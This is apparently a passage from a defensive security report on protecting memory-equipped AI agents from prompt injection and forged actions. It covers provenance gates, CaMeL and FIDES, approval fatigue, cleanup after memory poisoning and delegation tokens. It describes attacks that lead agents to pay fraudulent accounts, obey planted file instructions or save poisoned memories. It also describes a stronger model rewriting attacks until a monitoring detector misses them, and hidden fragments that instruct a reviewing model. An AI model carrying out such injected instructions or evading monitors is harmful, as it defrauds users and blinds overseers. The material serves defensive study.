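That study had no human participants, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested people, who approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt. When the prompt also showed the action's details, the relevant policy, the history and the consequences, they still approved 29 of 120, about a quarter. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent with the fuller prompt.

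ASU's separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. This was predictable, because no experiment let the attacker take over the computer's display, which is the attack the phone protects against. The phone's signature also gives others a record they can check.

Current tools often don't follow these rules. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test whether eight approval mechanisms in agent software let someone change an action between its approval and its execution, and four did.

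The table shows what each defence stops when it works as designed.

| Defence | Forged command | Forged agent | Forged memory | Forged schedule | Forged grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin check | Hostile page at a local port | No | Direct write from a hostile page | Hostile page at a local port | No |
| Secret token | Only if a hostile page sends it directly | No | Direct write from a hostile page | Direct write from a hostile page | Forged connection, but not an agent's click |
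| SameSite cookie | Hidden form, but not a link | No | Hidden form, but not a link | Hidden form, but not a link | No |
| No automatic submission | One-click link | One-click link | One-click link | One-click link | No |
| Settings closed to running text | No | Agent must still ask and has no timer | No | Yes | Yes, if grants count as settings |
| Confirmation of the exact target | If the user reads it | If it lists approvals and schedules | If saving requires it | If it shows the destination | If it shows the account and scope |

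### A gate that follows the source

A good confirmation screen still leaves open when to show it. Maloyan and Namiot propose a provenance gate, which requires the owner's approval only when an untrusted source has influenced an action. (Provenance is a record of which sources contributed to a piece of data or an action.)

The software gives each incoming item a label made up of a channel, a person and a device. The owner chooses which pairs of person and device to trust, and this defines a set of trusted labels, *T*. For an item *b*, *τ*(*b*) is the set of labels it received on arrival, and *Π*(*b*) is the set of labels from everything that contributed to it. When the agent derives a new item from *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the labels combine:

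*Π*(new item) = *τ*(*b*₁) ∪ *Π*(*b*₁) ∪ … ∪ *τ*(*b*ₙ) ∪ *Π*(*b*ₙ)

Labels accumulate and are never removed. A summary of a stranger's email keeps the stranger's label, and so does the model's paraphrase of that summary.

When the agent proposes an action *a*, the software collects everything that has been in the model's context since the session began, plus the details of the action itself. The combined labels of all these inputs are *Π*ₐ. If they all belong to *T*, the action can go ahead. Otherwise the owner has to approve a fingerprint of it:

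*δ*(*a*) = *H*(kind of action, inputs, details, target, owner's device)

*H* is SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The approval expires, works once, and arrives from a separate hardware device to which the model cannot write. The full rule is:

The check allows an action *a* if and only if its kind is on a fixed list, all its inputs have labels, and either *Π*ₐ ⊆ *T* or the owner has approved *δ*(*a*).

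The list covers actions with outside or lasting effects, such as sending messages, writing files, installing skills and changing schedules. The gate blocks any other operation that changes stored state.

In the daily health check, a stranger's email supplied the address for the results. Let *o* be the label for the owner's chat message and *e* the label for the stranger's email. *T* contains *o* but not *e*.

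1. The email arrives with label *e*, and the agent's memory note about it inherits *e*.
2. The owner asks for the health check. This request has label *o*.
3. The agent retrieves the note and writes a scheduled job that contains the stranger's address.
4. The job's combined labels are *Π*ₐ = {*e*, *o*}. Since *e* is not in *T*, the gate refuses to save the job without approval.
5. The owner's device shows the job and its destination. If the owner approves, the gate saves that exact job. A different address would produce a different fingerprint, so the approval would not match.

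If the owner had described the health check without mentioning the email and the agent had retrieved no note, *Π*ₐ would have been {*o*} and the gate would have saved the job immediately.

The fingerprint includes the list of inputs. If the agent reads another email after the owner approves a job but before the agent saves it, the list changes and the owner has to approve again.

Recurring jobs have a similar problem. Sending the results is also a restricted action, and the job's stored text still has the label *e*. Read literally, the rule would require the owner to approve every daily delivery, because each approval works only once. Maloyan and Namiot do not analyse this case, but they say that approving a skill when it loads does not authorise its later effects.

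The gate labels memories but does not block them. A stranger's false bank details for Harlow Joinery could still enter the memory of Marta's agent, and the agent could repeat them to her in chat. The gate would act only when the agent tried to pay.

### What the proof assumes and what exists

Maloyan and Namiot give a theorem that the gate carries out an action only if all its sources are trusted or the owner has approved its exact contents. It rests on seven assumptions:

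- Every read and write that matters passes through one of ten checkpoints, called hooks.
- Each label comes from an authenticated source, and the model cannot edit it.
- The software can list everything that influenced an action, and refuses the action if it cannot.
- Approvals arrive only through the protected hardware channel.
- Nobody can forge the owner's signature on an approval.
- A permanent record prevents anyone from using an approval twice.
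- The hash function is secure, and the same action always produces the same fingerprint.

Given these assumptions, the conclusion follows almost directly from the rule. The hard part is building software that satisfies them, especially the first. A skill that runs its own program might write a file without going through any hook, so the design also needs a sandbox to confine such programs.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a trusted source is honest. If an attacker controls a trusted colleague's laptop, messages from it still carry a trusted label.

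Maloyan and Namiot built five of the ten hooks, which are enough for the health-check example. They cover incoming content, memory writes, memory retrieval, tool-call construction and schedule changes. Using stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw, they showed that the gate refused the attacker's job and accepted one that came only from the owner. They have not built the hooks for creating and loading skills, running shell commands, writing files or sending data out.

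The 42 tests check the gate's code and the places in OpenClaw where it would fit. They do not measure how often attacks succeed against the gate or how much ordinary work it interrupts. A later study is meant to measure both and will include 50 harmless tasks.

### Keeping hostile text away from the planner

Maloyan and Namiot's gate lets the model read untrusted text and then checks what the model tries to do. Two earlier designs, CaMeL and FIDES, are meant to keep such text away from the planning model, which has access to the tools and chooses the actions. A second, quarantined model reads the text but cannot act.

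*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two designs differ. In CaMeL, the planner writes a complete program from the user's request before the system reads any outside data. In FIDES, the planner chooses one step at a time, and the software hides the contents of tool results.

FIDES also labels data by whether it can be trusted (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality). When trusted and untrusted data mix, the result is untrusted, as in the provenance gate. But in FIDES, hiding the untrusted text from the planner lets the planner keep a trusted label and continue without approval.

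Suppose Marta asks the agent to pay Harlow's latest invoice. CaMeL's planner might write a program that finds the invoice, reads the account number on it and sends the payment. A stranger's email cannot add a step to that program, but a fake invoice could still supply a fraudulent account number. CaMeL and FIDES therefore also need rules about data, such as one requiring account numbers to come from the firm's supplier list.

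Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where rules about data are harder to write because a click can have almost any effect. They omitted these rules and showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to an attacker's site. The planner had already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the attacker did not have to add one. The adapted system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

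Checking whether the user asked for an action remains difficult when the user's instructions are open-ended. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, much as Marta does with her month-end checklist. With CaMeL's data rules turned off, the planner wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, including an attacker's. Turning the rules on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

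Other evaluations disagree about how much these defenses reduce an agent's usefulness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports a modest loss on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found very few successful attacks, but in 5,581 cases the user's task failed along with the attack. In 4,706 of those, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. The attack rate was therefore low partly because the agent didn't finish its work. These failures may reflect a poor fit between CaMeL and this model, since CaMeL depends on the planner writing a complete, correct program.

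Microsoft has released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework. *APPA* (2026), which proposes a rival system, tested a FIDES configuration that did not check what passed from memory to the user. In one set of tests, 103 of 150 memory attacks got through. The result applies only to that configuration, but it shows that checks for persistent agents have to cover saved memories as well as incoming mail.

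SPIDES applies the approach to browsers. Website operators mark which parts of a page are trustworthy and who may read them, and the software hides the untrusted parts from the planner. With five recent models, it blocked all 56 attacks and completed 67.1 to 86.1 per cent of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. The design blocks every attack as long as the labels are correct and the user answers every approval request correctly. Zverev and colleagues simulated a user who always answered correctly, and they labelled the pages of their own test sites. Operators of real websites would have to be persuaded to label theirs.

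### Limiting what one session can do

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes a simpler approach that does not track individual pieces of data. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

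An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Marta's agent has all three, since it reads strangers' mail, opens the firm's files and makes payments. She could let it read mail only from trusted senders, or check its drafts before it writes to anyone other than trusted recipients. Developers can apply the rule by looking only at an agent's inputs and tools.

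The limit applies to each session separately, which is a weakness for agents with memory. On Monday, Marta's agent could read strangers' mail and the firm's files in a session that cannot send anything, and save a note with the false bank details. On Friday, a session that reads no mail could use those details to pay Harlow. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, but together they complete the attack. The limit prevents this only if Friday's session treats the note as untrustworthy input, which requires a label on the saved memory, as in the rule Piet and colleagues tested.

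### Would Marta have to approve everything?

The main objection to the provenance gate is that an agent that reads mail all day would need approval for nearly everything it does. The gate treats everything in the model's context as a possible influence, so one email from a stranger affects every later action in the session.

Suppose Marta's agent takes 40 restricted actions a day, such as payments, replies and changes to files. Before each one, it has read 20 emails in the same session, and 30 per cent of her mail comes from people she has not marked as trusted. If the emails are independent, the chance that all 20 come from trusted senders is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 per cent, so she would have to approve practically all 40 actions. At 20 seconds each, the approvals would take about 13 minutes a day. Over a year of 250 working days, she would handle about 10,000 requests. If five of those were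 forged, she would have to spot one forgery in every 2,000 requests.

Few people would still read approval requests carefully after nearly 2,000 of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and found 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference. An assistant should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking.

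One response is to give the agent narrower tasks. Marta's agent could prepare the monthly accounts in a session that reads only the firm's own records, so nothing in it would be labelled untrusted. Suppose this covers 10 of the 40 actions. Another session could sort strangers' mail without being able to send messages or make payments. When Yang, Hu and colleagues tested agents with malicious users, changing the interface reduced the share of exploitable flaws from 95 to 39 per cent, but some of the restrictive interfaces also prevented legitimate tasks.

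The other reply is to approve targets in advance. In ASU, the user can tick a box to allow similar actions. This permission fixes every recipient, account, file path and web address. Only the amount and the text can vary, within a cap and a length limit. The permission also expires and has a maximum number of uses. For example, Marta could allow payments of up to £2,000 to Harlow's existing account. If 24 of the remaining 30 actions a day go to targets like this, she has six left to approve.

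| Invented example | One session for everything | Narrow tasks and pre-approved targets |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions a day | 40 | 40 |
| In sessions without untrusted text | 0 | 10 |
| To pre-approved targets | 0 | 24 |
| Needing approval | 40 | 6 |
| Time spent approving | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Forged requests | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 300 |

The last row assumes that all five forgeries name a new target, because an attacker who wants the money would have to name one. Marta then sees the forgeries among far fewer routine requests, and each forgery shows an unfamiliar account.

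This weakens the provenance gate. Maloyan and Namiot's rule requires a new approval for each action that untrusted text has influenced, so their theorem would not cover the 24 pre-approved actions. A stranger could still make the agent overpay Harlow or put a phishing link in an email to a colleague. ASU's permissions also last for only one session, but Marta would need hers to last for weeks.

Pre-approval can also repeat a user's mistake. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a careless user with an agent that tried to reuse a permission for a new recipient. Offering a checkbox to allow similar actions raised the attack's success rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because one careless tick also approved the later uses.

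Evidence from real users is also discouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote their own rules for an agent with people who answered prompts as the agent worked. In an initial sample of 94 participants across three conditions, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompts. People who answered prompts still approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching actions they were shown. A permission for one exact account might do better because it is much narrower than a general rule that a user has to write, but the study did not test this.

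Measured approval counts are lower than those in Marta's first scenario. ASU required an average of 0.75 approvals per harmless AgentDojo task, and SPIDES required 1.84 per completed task. Both were measured on separate tasks, not over weeks of work by one agent with a growing memory. At these rates, an agent that handled 20 such tasks a day would need 15 approvals with ASU and about 37 with SPIDES.

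*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes reducing the number of approval prompts by having the user approve a whole plan once instead of each step. This suits an agent that can finalize its plan before reading anything untrusted, as CaMeL does.

Overnight jobs need a different arrangement because nobody is there to answer. Meta acknowledges that background processes fit its rule poorly for this reason. Marta could approve a job's targets when she creates it, and have the agent hold any action with a new target until morning. The agent would then pay a new supplier's invoice a few hours late, and a forged invoice would wait for her to check it.

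## Finding and removing what was forged

Suppose Harlow Joinery phones Marta to say its last two invoices are unpaid. The payment service's log lists both as paid by her. Each entry contains her name, a valid session and the connector she authorised, and only the account number is wrong. She can't tell from the log whether a stranger chose that account, so an investigator has to reconstruct what the agent had read before it paid.

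### What an investigator needs

Four kinds of record help to distinguish a forged action from a genuine one:

- the text the model had in front of it when it acted, including any memories it retrieved;
- the source of each memory, meaning when the agent saved it and what it had read in that session;
- the origin of each schedule, including whether the request for it came from the user's message, a link or a document;
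- every change to an approval setting, with its time and cause.

The source of a memory is often the hardest thing to recover. Azarafrooz points out in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) that agents also leave lasting traces in database rows, shared files and job queues, often with no link to the prompt that produced them. In one of his examples, an agent rewrites a secret from a settings file as a neutral sentence in a weekly digest, where nothing marks it as secret, and a later session sends the digest out with a status update.

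In an interview with Help Net Security, Cisco's Idan Habler calls a similar problem "trust laundering". Once an agent has mixed untrusted text with trusted data, the result looks like normal reasoning. If the text has also spread to other users or agents, investigators will need to search beyond the memory of Marta's agent.

OpenAI's logs for workspace agents contain much of what an investigator needs. According to OpenAI's April security overview, they record new agents and triggers, and each time an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory. Administrators can also retrieve every agent's full configuration, a log of changes to it and a trace of each run. It is unclear from the overview whether a memory's log entry identifies the email that led to it, but an investigator could look for that email by comparing the time of the entry with the run traces.

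After an attack like AgentForger, the log would probably list the victim as the agent's creator, because the builder worked in the victim's session. A better clue would be the first message to the builder, or the link that carried it, which might still be in the victim's mail. A security team could search for that link with queries like those Microsoft has published for finding suspicious links.

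Nearly all events appear in the logs within 30 minutes, but an agent that runs every five minutes can finish about six runs in that time. In April, OpenAI also offered no spending caps or alerts for individual agents.

### Reading many sessions together

An attacker can spread an attack over several sessions so that each session looks ordinary. Azarafrooz's benchmark, published in April 2026, tests whether a model can detect this. In one attack, an attacker posing as an engineer asks an agent what data it can reach. In later sessions, the attacker has the agent read a settings file, summarise it, encode the summary and send it to an outside address, supposedly for monitoring.

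The benchmark has 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, with only 109 attack messages across about 1,100 sessions. Half of the harmless scenarios resemble attacks, for example by ending a long run of routine approvals with one more request. The attacker usually speaks as the agent's user, so the benchmark measures how well detectors find scattered attacks in general, not just forgery.

Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first read each session separately, and the second read all of a scenario's sessions in one log. The third read up to 50 fragments that a ranking program had selected as the most surprising.

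He then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrite the attack sessions that the first detector had flagged. The rewriter kept details such as web addresses and file paths but made the requests sound like authorised work. It had up to six attempts at each session. After the rewriting, the first detector found nothing suspicious in any session for 12 of the 26 attacks.

| What the detector read | Original attacks caught, of 26 | Rewritten attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on ordinary work, of 14 | False alarms on attack-like work, of 14 |
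|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| All sessions in one log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Selected fragments | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Joining the logs reduced false alarms and revealed 5 of the 12 attacks that the separate checks could not detect, including one that used an agent's memory to pass on commands. However, it hid 6 attacks that the separate checks had caught, because a few suspicious sessions no longer stood out among dozens that looked authorised. Running both detectors would have caught 19 attacks, as many as using the selected fragments did, but with at least three times as many false alarms on attack-like work.

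The combined logs came to about 2.8 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. Even the longest prompt filled less than 15 per cent of the model's context window, so the detector missed attacks even though it had processed their full text. It also produced its result only after all the sessions had ended, which makes it more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one.

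Using a model to read logs also creates a risk, because the logs contain the attacker's text. Azarafrooz describes harmless-looking fragments that form an instruction to the reviewing model once the sessions are combined. An attacker can also add a last session claiming that the earlier ones were an authorised security drill. If this claim leads the detector to withdraw its alert, the benchmark counts the attack as missed.

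The ranking of the detectors is uncertain because there were only 26 attacks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 54 to 86 per cent for 19 detections and about 32 to 68 per cent for 13. The attacks were synthetic, and Anthropic models did both the rewriting and the detecting.

### Why a new password or a patch may not be enough

Marta might change her password first, but that may not cut off the stranger, who never signed in as her. Her connectors use tokens that the services issued earlier, and a service may keep accepting them after the password changes. If her agent approved access for a stranger's application, that application has its own token. A forged webhook needs no login, since the service sends the events automatically.

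Some services cancel certain tokens when a password changes, but the false bank details stay in the agent's memory. In one attack on OpenClaw, a hostile page guessed the Gateway's password and registered itself as a trusted device, so the owner would also have to check the list of devices.

A software update can also leave a forgery in place, as a flaw in Ruflo showed in July 2026. Ruflo is an open-source program for coordinating groups of agents in Claude Code and Codex. Its agents call their tools through the MCP bridge, which the default set-up exposed to the network without a login. The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026) reports that the bridge gave access to 233 tools. An attacker who could reach the bridge could run commands with a single web request.

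The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, received the maximum severity score of 10. It let an attacker read users' conversations, steal the keys Ruflo used to pay for AI models, and add false "patterns" to AgentDB, a store that influences what Ruflo's agents later produce. The break-in was not request forgery, because the attacker did not need a victim's browser or session. However, a false pattern could lead to forged actions if agents followed it while working for their users.

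According to Noma Security's *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability in Widely Adopted Open Source AI Agent* (2026), the firm reported the flaw on 30 June, Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, and Noma announced its findings on 29 July. From version 3.16.3, the bridge by default accepts connections only from the same machine, the command tool has extra controls, and the conversation database requires a login.

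None of these changes removes a false pattern that an attacker has already stored. Synack's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* quotes the official guidance: "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning." Under this guidance, operators should close the exposed ports, replace their AI provider keys, search the pattern store for false entries and check the conversation database for tampering. Noma also advises rebuilding Ruflo's containers from a clean copy, which would remove any program the attacker left inside them.

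Noma sells products that detect such attacks, but the project's own guidance supports Noma's warning. Noma's announcement describes a working demonstration against a default installation, but it mentions no victims and gives no figures for how often a false pattern changed what agents did.

### The order of removal

Deleting forged items one at a time can fail because one may restore another. Suppose the stranger's memory entry contains an instruction for Marta's agent to keep a nightly job running, and the job rewrites the entry. If Marta deletes only the entry, the job puts it back that night, and if she deletes only the job, the agent creates it again the next time it reads the entry. She has to stop both the agent and the job before she deletes the entry or the job.

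The attacks described so far suggest this order:

1. Pause every agent, schedule and event trigger. Include jobs in the computer's own scheduler and commands in start-up files, which can run without the agent.
2. Copy the logs, agent configurations, memories, skills and approval settings. Deleting a memory may destroy the only record of what it contained.
3. Close the way in, for example by updating the software, closing an exposed port or removing a hostile package.
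4. Cut off outside access at each service. Revoke unknown grants, delete unknown webhooks, mail filters and trusted devices, and then replace keys and passwords.
5. Delete forged agents and schedules, and restore the approval settings.
6. Remove altered skills, scripts and settings files.
7. Clean the memories and the working files that agents read.
8. Reconnect accounts one at a time, with approvals switched on, and check the first runs.

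The first steps should take minutes, because a forged grant or webhook can leak data even while every agent is paused. If the attacker still has access, the operator should block it first. An attacker who could still reach a Ruflo server could restart whatever its operator had paused. The operator should also close the port before replacing the keys, since an attacker who can still run commands can read the new ones.

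In a cleanup, skills and settings come before memories because they can write to memory or bypass it. After Cisco's MemoryTrap attack, for example, a developer who emptied only the memory files would have left the altered settings file in place.

A person should remove forged memories directly, because the agents in Xu and colleagues' tests left suspicious entries in place. That person must also remove the original email or document, because an agent that reads it again may save the same note. OpenAI keeps a workspace agent's ChatGPT and Slack memories separate, so both need to be checked, as removing an entry from one leaves any copy in the other.

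Restoring a backup may be quicker than searching for individual forged entries. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source tool that takes snapshots of an agent's memory, so an operator can return it to an earlier state. The operator has to know when the attack began, because a snapshot taken after that would bring the forgery back. Restoring a snapshot from before the attack also deletes everything genuine that the agent has saved since.

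The tool also stores hashes of entries that should never change and raises an alert if one does. In a test, it caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. Its other checks look for signs such as injection phrases, leaked passwords and unusually large entries. False bank details for Harlow contain none of these, so they would probably pass unless the supplier's account was among the hashed entries.

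Workspace agents keep a version history, so if someone has altered a genuine agent, a builder can republish an earlier version. An agent like the one in AgentForger has no safe version to restore, because even its first version was the attacker's, so an administrator should delete it.

### Naming the agent as well as the user

Investigations would be easier if logs separated what Marta did from what her agent did. RFC 8693, an OAuth standard published in 2020, provides a way to do this called token exchange. The agent's software sends an authorisation server two tokens, one representing Marta and one representing the agent. The server can return a new token that names Marta as the subject and the agent as the actor. A service that receives this token can log that the agent made the payment for Marta.

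The standard calls this delegation and contrasts it with impersonation, in which the new token names only the user and doesn't show the service that an agent is involved. A delegation token can also record a chain of actors. If Marta's mail agent passes a task to a finance agent, the token can name the finance agent as the current actor and the mail agent as an earlier one. Earlier actors are listed only for information, and the service must ignore them when deciding what to allow.

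Token exchange does not by itself ask the user to approve a particular agent. *On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, a 2025 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, would add this step. The consent request would name the agent, and the agent would have to prove its identity before receiving a token. The draft is only a proposal, and services don't have to support it.

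Kim and Kim give each agent its own login. In their example, a user called Alice has separate agents for business, personal and casual tasks. The authorisation service issues each temporary key to one agent, records that agent as the key's owner and refuses to issue the key to it again. A website that uses the service can therefore distinguish Alice's agents from Alice, and an investigator could find out which agent held a key.

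In OpenAI's system, administrators also control who may publish workspace agents, with a separate permission for agents that use a shared connection. They can switch off an app's write actions, restrict the details of requests across the workspace, and unpublish or delete an agent.

Shared connections make it harder to tell who started an action. If five colleagues use the same agent in Slack, the outside service receives every request from the same account. A dedicated service account separates the agent's actions from anyone's personal actions, but an investigator still needs OpenAI's records to tell which colleague started a run.

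A separate identity helps most when the agent itself is forged. If the victim's mail service had recorded "TASK Mail Operator" as the sender, an investigator would have known which agent to look for. The identity would also let an administrator revoke that agent's access without disconnecting the others.

For the payments to Harlow's false account, a delegation token would correctly name Marta as the user and her own agent as the actor. It would show that she did not make the payments by hand, but it would not identify the stranger. To trace the payments to the stranger's email, an investigator would need something like Maloyan and Namiot's provenance labels, kept with the payment record. If the payment had passed from a mail agent to a finance agent, the token would at least point the investigator to the mail agent's session, where the email might still be.
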